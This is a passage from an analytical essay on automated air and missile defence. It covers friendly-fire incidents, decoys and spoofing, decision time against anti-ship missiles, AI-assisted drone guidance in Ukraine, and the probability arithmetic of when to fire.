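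(Higby credits the same 67 Sparrows with 23 kills, or 34 per cent. He counts aircraft destroyed, and two missiles can hit one aircraft.)

The Sidewinder is a short-range missile that pilots mostly fire at aircraft they can see, so looser identification rules should have had little effect on its hit rate. Yet that rate rose about 3.5-fold between 1972 and 1991, while the Sparrow's rose almost fivefold. Most of the Sparrow's improvement therefore probably had the same causes as the Sidewinder's, such as solid-state electronics in place of vacuum tubes, more realistic training, or easier targets.

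In Israel's 1982 war with Syria over Lebanon, Israeli pilots fired 23 radar missiles and made 12 kills, a rate of 52 per cent, by Higby's count. All but one of those kills were within visual range. Israel claimed 85 victories and no losses in air combat. A well-trained air force with modern missiles could evidently win by a wide margin while still fighting mostly at close range.

Stillion and Higby disagree about how capable Iraq's air force was. Stillion argues that it was probably better equipped relative to the Americans than North Vietnam's had been, and that many of its pilots had fought Iran. Higby says that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action once an American radar had locked on to them, because of poor training or faulty warning receivers. Flying straight on would have made them much easier to hit, whatever their experience.

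Better identification made long-range combat practical. American pilots went from two kills beyond visual range in all of the Vietnam War to between five and 16 in a few weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, where only four of the 33 engagements involved much manoeuvring. They had regained the early shot that Momyer's pilots had given up, but it is much less clear that they needed it to win. Higby observes that firing beyond visual range seems to work best where a force needs it least, because AWACS aircraft can stay overhead only if the enemy is too weak to drive them off.

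### Two Black Hawks in 1994

Three years later, American pilots with the same type of fighter and the same type of radar aircraft killed 26 people on their own side. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes how two F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 detected two helicopters. These were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives on a relief operation. The pilots tried and failed to identify them electronically, and twice reported this to the AWACS crew, who knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell them.

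The pilots then flew past to look, as the Vietnam rule had required, making one pass each. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them resemble the Hind, a stub-winged, Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds and shot one down, and his wingman shot down the other at his direction. Everyone on board died. Investigators later judged the visual check inadequate. Both pilots were barred from flying for three years, and three members of the AWACS crew received similar punishments.

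A wingman who has just heard his leader call out an enemy may see what he expects to see, so his look may not be an independent check. Nothing in Newdick's account suggests that the helicopters were about to attack anyone. A jet can easily catch a helicopter, so the pilots could have made another pass or asked the AWACS crew directly whether any friendly helicopters were nearby.

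## Decoys and false signals that trigger automatic defences

An enemy can deliberately make something look like an attacker, just as the Tornado over Kuwait and the airliner over the Persian Gulf looked like one by accident. If he knows what makes a weapon fire, he can choose when it fires and at what. The faster and more consistently it responds, the more he can rely on that response.

Attackers have used bait to make a defence reveal its position and waste its missiles. In principle, bait could also make a defence hit something its owner values, though the best-documented case, from 1991, was an accident.

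### Radars in the Bekaa Valley and over Baghdad

A battery that guides its missiles by radar has to transmit to aim, and anti-radiation missiles can home in on its transmissions. The crew are safer with the radar off, but then they can hardly hit anything. A decoy aircraft tempts them to switch it on at a moment that suits the attacker.

Israel took up this method during its 1973 war with Egypt and Syria. It had lost 50 aircraft in the first three days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). A US Air Force doctrine journal recounts that the Israelis flew American-made target drones towards the enemy's radars and guns to expose them, while signals specialists worked out their positions. The Israelis then used the same drones to imitate a bombing raid, and sent in the real bombers once the defences had engaged the drones.

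By June 1982 Syria had 19 missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israeli drones had been triggering the radars there for months, according to the Williams Foundation (2018), an Australian think tank. On the afternoon of 9 June, Syrian commanders ordered their own fighters to land. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, said the Syrians wanted a "free-fire zone" in which their batteries could shoot at anything that flew. The order removed the risk of friendly fire, which might have made the crews hesitate. Israeli drones went in first, the Syrian radars came on, and F-4s attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles. Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours and lost no aircraft.

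The decoy drones were only partly responsible for Israel's success. Camera drones had already found every battery that morning, and Israeli pilots had practised for months against dummy sites in the desert. Ivry called the absence of losses "mainly luck".

The United States used decoys in a similar way over Iraq in 1991. Major General John Corder, who directed air operations at Central Command, listed them among the tools for suppressing Iraq's air defences, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Air Force had converted 44 target drones into decoys. According to the most detailed account, on the enthusiasts' website dstorm.eu, 37 of them took off on the first night, mostly in groups of three. They flew more than 500 kilometres and circled Baghdad for up to 20 minutes, while coalition aircraft attacked the radars that searched for them. Navy pilots dropped smaller decoys from their jets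 the same night.

The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* credits the drones with "significantly" reducing coalition losses, but gives no figure. A figure would be hard to calculate because the coalition was also using jamming and stealth aircraft that night.

Iraqi crews learned from this and, according to an Aviation Week report quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2015), began firing missiles with their radars off whenever allied aircraft were nearby. This protected the radars, but a missile without radar guidance has little chance of hitting a jet, so the decoys helped reduce the threat even from crews who no longer fell for them.

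### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Late on 25 March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system fired a volley of interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. Hamas had launched no rockets. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20 interceptors at some $50,000 each. Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, reports 10 at $100,000 each, which also totals $1 million, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10 at $50,000 each.

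Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, who commanded Israel's air defences, said that the system had mistaken the gunfire for rockets heading towards the community of Zikim. His forces had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border, and he did not blame the crew or a malfunction. He described a constant tension between catching every rocket and avoiding false alarms. Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* also quotes him as saying "we had five seconds to decide", which suggests that people had some part in the launch.

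Nothing indicates that Hamas meant to trigger the interceptors. But Business Insider pointed out that doing so deliberately would be an extremely efficient way to drain Israel's defences, since the ammunition costs so little. Haimovitch's choice makes sense as long as false launches happen by chance. A million dollars is a small price for stopping a rocket that might hit a village, and one false launch every year or so is tolerable. If Hamas could cause one every night, Israel would have to lower the sensitivity and accept a greater risk of missing a rocket. Hamas also had some influence over the setting, because Israel had raised it in response to tension, which Hamas could help create.

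Launching the interceptors also set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters shortly before midnight, and Gross notes that such alarms may make people slower to react to the next one. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions, although nobody had fired a rocket.

### Russian decoys over Ukraine

Russia has used decoys deliberately and on a far larger scale. In late 2022 it devised Operation False Target, a plan to hide armed drones among dozens of unarmed ones, some packed with rags or foam, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses deadly thermobaric drones alongside decoys against Ukraine* (2024), which summarises an Associated Press investigation. A factory in the Alabuga industrial zone, east of Moscow, makes both kinds. The armed drones are mostly versions of Iran's Shahed, and the most common decoy is the Gerbera, a plywood and foam drone that imitates the Shahed.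 The Associated Press's *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* found that radar operators, marksmen and electronics experts could not tell which drones in the sky were armed.

According to the Associated Press, decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending in late 2024. The share has since fallen. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones, leaving about 40 per cent as decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40 per cent for large raids in mid-2026, and reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys that year. If defenders cannot tell the two apart in flight, someone must have estimated these shares afterwards, presumably from wreckage and how the drones behaved.

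Some Gerbera decoys also carry equipment for locating air defences, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role*. A crew that fires a missile at one may therefore waste the missile and reveal its own position.

It is harder to say how well the decoys work. Ukraine intercepted 81 per cent of drones in December 2025 and missed 987, according to figures that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compiles from Ukrainian air force reports. Depending on how many of those 987 were decoys, Ukraine stopped anywhere from 68 per cent of the strike drones, if none were, to all of them, if all were. For April 2026 the foundation counted 722 drones that got through and 595 hits, so most of those 722 were probably armed.

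Both governments also have reasons to exaggerate. Russia claimed to have intercepted 8,973 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, and Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* treats inflation in such figures as routine. Ukraine's government wants to reassure its citizens and persuade its allies to send more missiles. Even accurate counts could not show how many strike drones would have got through without the decoys, because Russia changed the size of its raids, their routes and the types of drone at the same time.

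### What it costs to shoot down a decoy

Suppose a raid has 60 Shaheds at $60,000 each and 40 Gerberas at $10,000 each. The Gerberas add 11 per cent to the cost of the raid but increase the number of targets by two-thirds. Whether they are worth it depends largely on what the defender fires at them.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) puts the Gerbera's price at about $10,000, while Frontliner puts it at $2,000 to $3,000, and the table uses both. The $50,000 missile is priced at the lower of the reported Iron Dome figures, and the prices of the interceptor drone and the Patriot missile are round figures. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, succeed in just over 60 per cent of missions. If each interceptor costs $3,000, the defender would spend about $5,000 for every drone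 destroyed. The table assumes that the missiles never miss, which favours them.

| What the defender fires | Cost per decoy destroyed | Compared with a $10,000 decoy | Compared with a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, $3,000 | $5,000 | Half | 2 times |
| Small missile, $50,000 | $50,000 | 5 times | 20 times |
| Patriot missile, $4 million | $4 million | 400 times | 1,600 times |

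A defender with enough cheap interceptors can shoot at everything and hardly needs to know which drones are decoys. Ukraine has moved in this direction. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes a Ukrainian commander who said interceptors were responsible for 30 per cent of the drones destroyed by the end of that winter.

Whether a shot is worth its price also depends on the damage the drone could do. If an armed Gerbera would do $1 million of damage, a $5,000 shot is worth taking even if only one Gerbera in 200 is armed. A $4 million Patriot missile would not be worth it, on cost alone, even if every Gerbera were armed. The potential damage matters more now that some Gerberas do carry explosives. Euromaidan Press reported in July 2026 that Russia had begun fitting explosive Gerberas with the AI-assisted targeting used on its larger drones. On those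 larger drones, an operator picks out a truck or a locomotive from about a kilometre away, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the radio link. Crews who had learned to ignore anything that looked like a Gerbera would now let some real attacks through.

Running out of missiles can be worse than overspending on them. Ukraine is very short of Patriot missiles, but decoy drones probably did not cause much of the shortage. Frontliner reports that the manufacturer can build up to 52 a month, while Russia launched 107 ballistic missiles in the first 20 days of July 2026. Ukrainian crews had already cut back from two or three interceptors per target to one. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggests that American use of interceptors in the war with Iran may also have reduced supplies. The interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37 per cent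 in the first quarter to 17 per cent in April.

There is better evidence that mass drone raids, including decoys, wore down the cheaper defences. Re: Russia (2025) reports that as guided rockets ran short in 2025, Ukraine relied more on helicopters and fighters to shoot down drones, and lost an F-16 while doing so.

Russia has adapted to Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) describes Russian drones with rear-facing infrared lights to blind the interceptors' pilots. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) shows that Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. These reach up to 500 kilometres an hour, and Frontliner reported in July that Ukraine's interceptor drones could not shoot them down. This increase in speed hurt the interceptors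 more than any other change, which supports the argument that the faster side wins. But the increase was in how fast the attacking drones flew, and a quicker decision to launch would not have let a slow interceptor catch one.

### The Phalanx that hit a battleship

On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was near the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions from the Persian Gulf. The Jarrett's crew had set their Phalanx gun to automatic mode. When the Missouri's crew launched chaff to mislead Iraqi missiles, the Phalanx fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

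The Pentagon report places this incident during a real attack, when a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile, and says that the gun "malfunctioned". The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later the same day, during a false alarm. The crew of another British ship had seen smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that a missile was probably on its way. If this version is right, there was no enemy missile: the explosion on land led to a warning, the warning led to a launch of chaff, and the chaff led to a burst of gunfire at an American ship.

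Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, so the Phalanx may have worked as designed, rather than malfunctioned, when something on its radar met the criteria for a threat. The Stark's captain said he kept his own Phalanx out of automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His caution may have done far more harm than the Jarrett's readiness, which left the Missouri with a few dents and a hole.

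An enemy could in theory use a false target to make a ship's automatic gun fire towards a friendly ship, as the Missouri's crew did by accident. The enemy would have to place the false target in line with the friendly ship and within the gun's short range, and anyone who could do that could probably send a real missile instead.

Missiles launched at decoys can also land on the people they are supposed to protect. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones, many of them Gerbera decoys, entered Poland. A missile damaged a house in the village of Wyryki that night, and a Polish minister later said everything pointed to it having come from a Polish fighter jet.

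### False positions and disguised aircraft

Why those drones entered Poland is disputed. The Polish government considered it deliberate. CAPSS (2025), an Indian research centre, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports suggesting that electronic warfare had diverted them. The evidence is thin, but this is technically possible.

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals from several satellites. An error of a millionth of a second in one signal shifts the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres. An attacker can broadcast imitations that at first match the real signals, make them slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them, and then gradually change their timing. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas used this method to steer a 65-metre yacht off course, with the owner's permission, and the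 ship's instruments raised no alarm. A weapon misled in this way would fly to the wrong place even if its steering worked correctly.

Designers can partly protect weapons against false signals. An inertial navigation unit tracks a drone's movements with internal sensors, so it uses no outside signal that could be falsified, but its errors grow over time. A directional antenna can reject signals that arrive from the wrong direction. According to Euromaidan Press, the newest Gerberas have both an inertial unit and a jam-resistant antenna called Kometa, so even a $10,000 drone now has some protection.

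A weapon can also navigate or recognise its target by comparing its camera's view with stored images. This avoids the radio signals but gives the enemy a reason to change how things look. In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

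No published evidence shows that the tyres ever saved a bomber. When Ukrainian drones struck several Russian airfields in June 2025, their footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft they attacked. Pilots guided the drones by video, so the attack did not test whether tyres can fool a weapon that has to recognise its target without human help. In the laboratory, researchers have fooled image-recognition software with much subtler changes, but they could usually keep trying until one worked.

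### People take the bait too

Defenders of automation can point out that people were operating the Syrian and Iraqi radars. Doctrine and confidence led Syrian crews to switch on their radars when Israel wanted them to, and no software was to blame. Replacing an automatic mode with a person achieves little if the Army has trained that person to respond the same way every time.

People can at least change their behaviour without waiting for an engineer, as the Iraqi crews did when they turned off their radars. An automatic weapon keeps responding to the same trigger until somebody notices and changes its settings. If every battery runs the same software, an attacker can expect a trigger that works on one to work on the others. Once the defenders find the weakness, though, the shared software helps them, because they can correct every battery at once instead of retraining thousands of operators.

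A defence is also harder to bait if its responses vary. Crews can switch their radars on at irregular intervals, keep some batteries silent, and move the others before attackers can use what they have learned. They can save certain radar frequencies for wartime, so that drones sent in peacetime can't record them. A computer may be better than a person at making these choices unpredictable, since people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns.

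But a battery's own side also has to predict its behaviour. A pilot returning with a damaged aircraft needs to know which route and which signals will keep the battery from firing at him, so commanders have much more freedom to vary when a radar transmits than what the battery treats as hostile. They also can't let a battery ignore a random share of incoming missiles if a single hit could destroy a city block.

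Taking longer to decide helps only if a longer look can distinguish a false target from a real one. The drones over Baghdad circled for up to 20 minutes without dropping a bomb, and a patient crew might have noticed that real bombers were unlikely to do that. Haimovitch's crews had five seconds, so to avoid firing at the bullets they would have needed another sensor that could tell gunfire from a rocket within that time.

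## Battles in which slowness lost

A crew can spend only part of a threat's approach deciding, because it takes time for their radar to establish a track and for their interceptor to reach the threat. The time they have to decide is (D − d) / v − t, where D is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, d is the distance at which the crew wants to hit it, v is the threat's speed, and t is the tracking time plus the interceptor's flight time.

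Sea-skimming missiles leave defenders little time because the curve of the earth hides them until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at three metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) gives the speed of the French-made Exocet as Mach 0.93, or about 316 metres a second, and StrategyPage (2006) puts the Chinese-made C-802 at about 250 metres a second. The other speeds in the table are round figures. In every row, tracking takes ten seconds. The interceptor flies for eight seconds to meet a sea-skimmer five kilometres away, and for 20 seconds to meet a ballistic missile 15 kilometres away.

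| Threat | First seen at | Speed (metres a second) | Time to reach the meeting point | Tracking and interceptor flight | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-802 | 25 km | 250 | 80 s | 18 s | 62 s |
| Exocet | 25 km | 316 | 63 s | 18 s | 45 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 25 km | 850 | 24 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 1,700 | 50 s | 30 s | 20 s |
| The same, seen earlier | 200 km | 1,700 | 109 s | 30 s | 79 s |

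A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and perhaps a second to choose between two buttons. Working out what a signal means takes far longer. Captain Rogers on the Vincennes had more than three minutes and still misidentified the aircraft. Forty-five seconds is enough for an alert crew to approve a shot at an Exocet, but not for a crew who must first find the right officer. In six seconds, people can do little more than carry out a decision they have already made.

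Detecting a threat further away increases the time left to decide more than proportionally, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take the same time however early the radar detects the threat. Doubling the detection distance for the ballistic missile roughly quadruples the decision time. At sea, a radar aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon almost 400 kilometres away. A navy can buy such aircraft instead of handing the decision to a machine, provided the enemy can't drive them off.

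### HMS Sheffield

The British had no radar aircraft in the Falklands War. On 4 May 1982, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet missile at the British task force, and one hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield. The official toll was 20 dead and 26 injured (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 2001). The crew abandoned the ship about four hours later, and it sank six days after the attack.

Schulte, then a US Navy lieutenant, blamed limited space and a lack of forewarning, but he was writing while the board of inquiry's report was still secret. The government published a censored version in 2006, according to MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006), and declassified the full report in 2017. Beedall's summary of the full report in *Peace and the Royal Navy* shows that there was a warning. A nearby destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the approaching jets, but the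 warfare officer on duty in Sheffield's operations room did not react. The officer responsible for air defence was having coffee in the wardroom, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. When the missiles came into view, the officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" and did not warn the crew.

The jets fired from 20 to 30 miles away, so the missile was in the air for roughly two minutes. British procedure was to turn towards the threat and fire chaff, which Glasgow did. The board thought that if Sheffield's crew had done everything correctly and quickly, "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack".

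Sheffield did lose because of slowness, but unreliable warnings were part of the reason for that slowness. The crew had come to think the Exocet threat overrated and had dismissed an earlier alarm as false. The officer coordinating air defence from the carrier Invincible judged Glasgow's radar contacts false too. Sheffield's own warning receiver could not pick up the jets' radar at the critical moment because somebody was using the ship's satellite link. As on the Stark, where a sailor had switched off the alarm, repeated false warnings had made people slow to believe a real one.

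It's also unclear how much a more automatic weapon would have helped. Sheffield had no close-range gun like the Phalanx, and her Sea Dart missiles were poor against very low-flying targets. Her best defence was probably chaff, which a crew can fire on suspicion because it rarely harms anyone in a false alarm.

Chaff can divert a missile into another ship, though. On 25 May the crew of HMS Ambuscade used it to draw off two Exocets, which then hit the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor. By Schulte's count, 12 sailors died.

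### What a timely reaction is worth

Schulte compiled data on nearly every anti-ship cruise missile fired in combat between 1967 and 1992. Of the 38 missiles fired at ships that could have defended themselves but did not, 26 hit (68 per cent). Of the 121 fired at ships that did defend themselves, 32 hit (26 per cent).

The gap exaggerates the value of reacting, because 47 of those 121 missiles were Soviet-made Styx fired in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and all 47 missed. The Styx was a poor weapon against small, fast boats using chaff and jamming. Off Baltim in Egypt, four Egyptian boats fired first, launching 16 Styx missiles from about 25 nautical miles, twice the range of Israel's missiles. All 16 missed, so the Israelis could close in and sink three of the four boats.

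Without the Styx, 63 per cent of missiles hit when the target ship did nothing (17 of 27), and 43 per cent hit when it reacted (32 of 74). Reacting still seems to help, but with so few missiles, many of them fired together, the remaining difference could be partly chance. The crews who reacted may also have been better trained or had earlier warning.

Most of the successful defences relied on misleading the missile. Schulte found one confirmed case of a ship shooting one down, when HMS Gloucester protected the Missouri in 1991. *A Flotilla to Support a Strategy of Offshore Control* (2012) covers more than 200 missiles and concludes that the successful defences used means other than surface-to-air missiles. Better weapons have since changed this. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research institute, estimates that no missile hit a warship in the first months of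 the Red Sea campaign that began in late 2023. He cautions that too few cases have occurred since 1994 to settle whether attack or defence has the advantage.

### INS Hanit

On the evening of 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette Hanit near the helicopter pad and killed four sailors. The ship was about ten miles off the coast of Lebanon. At that distance the missile needed just over a minute to arrive, which left an estimated half a minute or slightly more to decide how to respond. The crew were preparing for Sabbath dinner and used none of that time, and for a while afterwards they didn't know what had hit them.

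The Hanit carried Barak, a system that can shoot down such missiles automatically, but the system was off. The navy explained the next day that Barak could fire at any approaching missile or aircraft, and many Israeli aircraft were operating nearby, according to Greenberg in *Inquiry*. Navy sources said they would have switched it on if they had known Hezbollah had missiles of this kind.

A later panel under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that the decision had been less orderly. The Jerusalem Post reports that an officer had switched Barak off an hour before the attack without telling the captain. Greenberg, in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, adds that the crew had not told the captain about a fault in one of the ship's main radars either. Military intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one officer had raised the possibility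 on a "gut feeling", but senior officers on the ship had dismissed it as imaginary. Schulte writes that Israeli intelligence had also known of the missile threat before Egypt sank the destroyer Eilat in 1967, but had not told her captain.

The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, attributed the officer's action to the general belief that there was no missile threat, rather than to concern for friendly aircraft. The two explanations are compatible, because if the chance of a missile is zero, even a tiny risk to one's own pilots is a good reason to switch the system off. Concern for friendly aircraft did influence the outcome, but only because the navy had so badly underestimated the chance of an attack.

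Crews on two other Israeli ships detected the missile but mistook it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. Ben-Bashat therefore concluded that the strike could not have been prevented even if the Hanit's instruments had all been working. The panel thought it should have been prevented. Ben-Bashat's argument works for a ship whose crew must approve each shot, because the Hanit's crew would probably have made the same mistake. In automatic mode, Barak might have fired at the missile whatever the crew believed. It might also have fired at an Israeli jet on another evening, and no inquiry has estimated how likely that was.

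Katz reports in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers* that the captain was reprimanded and could not hold a combat post in his next assignment, and that the officer who had switched off Barak could no longer serve on ships.

The attackers also had trouble identifying targets. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) reports that one of the two missiles Hezbollah fired hit a small merchant ship with an Egyptian crew about 35 miles offshore.

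### Many missiles at once

In a saturation attack, the enemy fires more missiles at once than a defence can handle in the time available. Suppose a ship's crew have 45 seconds and need 15 to check and approve each shot. They can fire at only three Exocets, so if eight arrive together, five get through, however good the interceptors are. In Schulte's data, an average of 1.2 hits was enough to put a ship out of action.

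Adding operators would help less than you would expect from the arithmetic, because they would have to coordinate to avoid firing at the same missile while leaving another alone. Software can assign an interceptor to each target in a fraction of a second, but the ship still needs enough launchers and guidance radars.

This is why Hawley, who spent years warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack. He means that people set the goals and monitor the system loosely but can still overrule an engagement. He thinks operators who tried to control each shot could be overwhelmed. He also says that operators who trust the system too little, the opposite of the error he saw in 2003, may not give it the freedom it needs in such an attack. He considers even a single ballistic missile engagement too complex and fast for a person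 to direct in detail.

But a commander can authorise an engagement without directing it. On seeing eight missiles coming, the commander can make one decision, to switch the defence to automatic, instead of eight decisions at under six seconds each. That decision is also easier than one about a single radar track, because eight fast objects arriving together from the enemy's coast are unlikely to be airliners, though a single radar fault could have produced them all. An enemy who knows about the switch could still use cheap decoys to try to get the commander to make it, which would endanger any friendly aircraft in the area.

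The case for automating naval defenses against saturation attacks rests mainly on such calculations. Wills notes that no modern naval force has yet faced the kind of mass salvo that naval theorists describe.

### Drones that finish the attack without their pilot

Much more recent evidence comes from Ukraine. Russian jammers are often close to the target, so a pilot's radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. Many Ukrainian drones now have terminal guidance like that on Russia's larger drones. The pilot locks the guidance onto a target before the link fails. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

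Published hit rates are scarce and come from people with a stake in them. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones were hitting their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Claims about guided drones are usually ratios. United24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites Forces News data that AI assistance makes even inexperienced pilots up to four times more effective. People quote the same figure for a guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes for about $50, so it may have come from a manufacturer.

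The two numbers cannot both apply to the same pilots, since nobody who hits 30 per cent of the time can improve fourfold. A fourfold improvement could be true of a beginner who hits one time in ten, or of any pilot under heavy jamming. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar pilots attacking similar targets under similar jamming, with the feature on and off, and nobody has published such a comparison.

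A pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground.

Ukraine's use of the feature is better documented than its effectiveness. Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to 2026. In September, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which can fly over 200 kilometres, in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. The reported numbers are smaller for interceptions of Russian attack drones. A New York Times report that JL (2026) reproduced in June counts dozens of AI-assisted interceptions since November. Ukraine would be unlikely to keep buying the feature on this scale during a war if it did not help, but the purchases don't show how often the drones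 hit their targets.

Little of this advantage comes from deciding faster. Usually a person has already chosen the target, and the software helps the drone hit it despite jamming. (The Hornet may be an exception, since Janes describes its tracking system as able to detect targets autonomously.) A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in 11 seconds, so the software has little time to drift onto the wrong object. The feature makes the weapon more reliable by reducing misses. Neither side has published figures on whether it also causes false engagements, for instance when the lock jumps from a truck to a car beside it.

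### When speed was worth the risk

In these cases, speed and automation had the most to offer where few friendly forces or civilians were nearby, the threat was hard to mistake for anything else, and holding fire could lead to heavy losses. Sheffield was in a declared war zone with no airliners. British Harriers were flying there, but chaff could not have shot one down, and doing nothing led to the loss of the destroyer and 20 lives. In Ukraine, front-line drones mostly attack where few civilians remain, after a pilot has looked at the target. A wasted drone costs little, but thousands of drones can decide whether troops hold a position.

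The Hanit fits least well, because many of her own side's aircraft were flying in the area. However, an object flying a few metres above the waves at 250 metres a second, from an enemy shore towards a warship, is rarely a friendly jet. If Barak's settings allowed it, the navy could have limited automatic fire to objects that low and that fast, and asked its pilots to fly higher near the ships. Those criteria would have been far narrower than the ones the Tornado matched in 2003.

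## The mathematics of when to fire

Anyone who lets a system like the Hanit's Barak fire automatically is betting on how likely an approaching object is to be an enemy. That likelihood depends on both the sensor readings and the base rate, which is the share of all objects in view that are enemies.

### How often a "hostile" label is right

The Defense Science Board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile in Iraq in 2003. Suppose a system labels 99 per cent of enemy missiles "hostile" and gives the same label to one friendly aircraft in 10,000. For every enemy missile, it produces on average 0.99 correct "hostile" labels and 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4 false ones. So the chance that a "hostile" label is right is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.4), or about 71 per cent.

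If the system mislabels one friend in 1,000, it produces four false "hostile" labels per enemy, and the chance that a "hostile" label is correct falls to 0.99 / (0.99 + 4) = 0.20. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, even though four out of five of its "hostile" labels would be wrong.

These error rates are invented but plausible, because Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003 and also raised false alarms that did not lead to a shot.

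The base rate varies more than the calculations imply. If a satellite has just detected a launch, an object on the predicted path is far more likely to be a missile than one that appears on a quiet night, so a well-informed crew shouldn't use the average for the whole war. Commanders can also change the base rate by setting up safe return corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended. If nearly all friendly pilots stay inside them, a larger share of the objects outside will be hostile.

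### How sure a crew should be

Let p be the probability that an object is an enemy, C the cost of a false engagement and M the cost of a missed one. Firing costs (1 − p) × C on average, and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is cheaper when

p > C / (C + M)

If hitting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the threshold is 0.8, so a crew that is 71 per cent sure the target is an enemy should not fire yet. At 71 per cent, firing is right only if hitting a friend is less than about 2.5 times as bad as missing an enemy, so an officer can apply the rule without putting an exact figure on either harm.

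The same threshold applies to machine-learning systems. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that, for some standard methods, changing the mix of training examples has little effect on the resulting system. This favours setting the threshold separately from training, which also lets commanders change it without retraining the system.

The effect of a second look is easiest to calculate using odds. The 71 per cent case has odds of 0.99 to 0.4, or about 2.5 to 1. If an independent second look gives a result ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, the odds become 25 to 1, or 96 per cent, and the crew should fire. In the 20 per cent case, the same second look raises the probability to only 71 per cent.

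The threshold compares firing now with not firing at all, but crews can often wait. Suppose both errors do the same harm, M, so a 71 per cent chance that the target is an enemy is enough to justify firing. Suppose also that a second look would flag 90 per cent of enemies and 9 per cent of friends. The expected harm from firing at once is 0.29M. Waiting for the second look and acting on it reduces this to about 0.10M if the delay is harmless. The expected harm is higher if an enemy might strike first, but waiting is still better unless the chance of an enemy doing so exceeds about 30 per cent.

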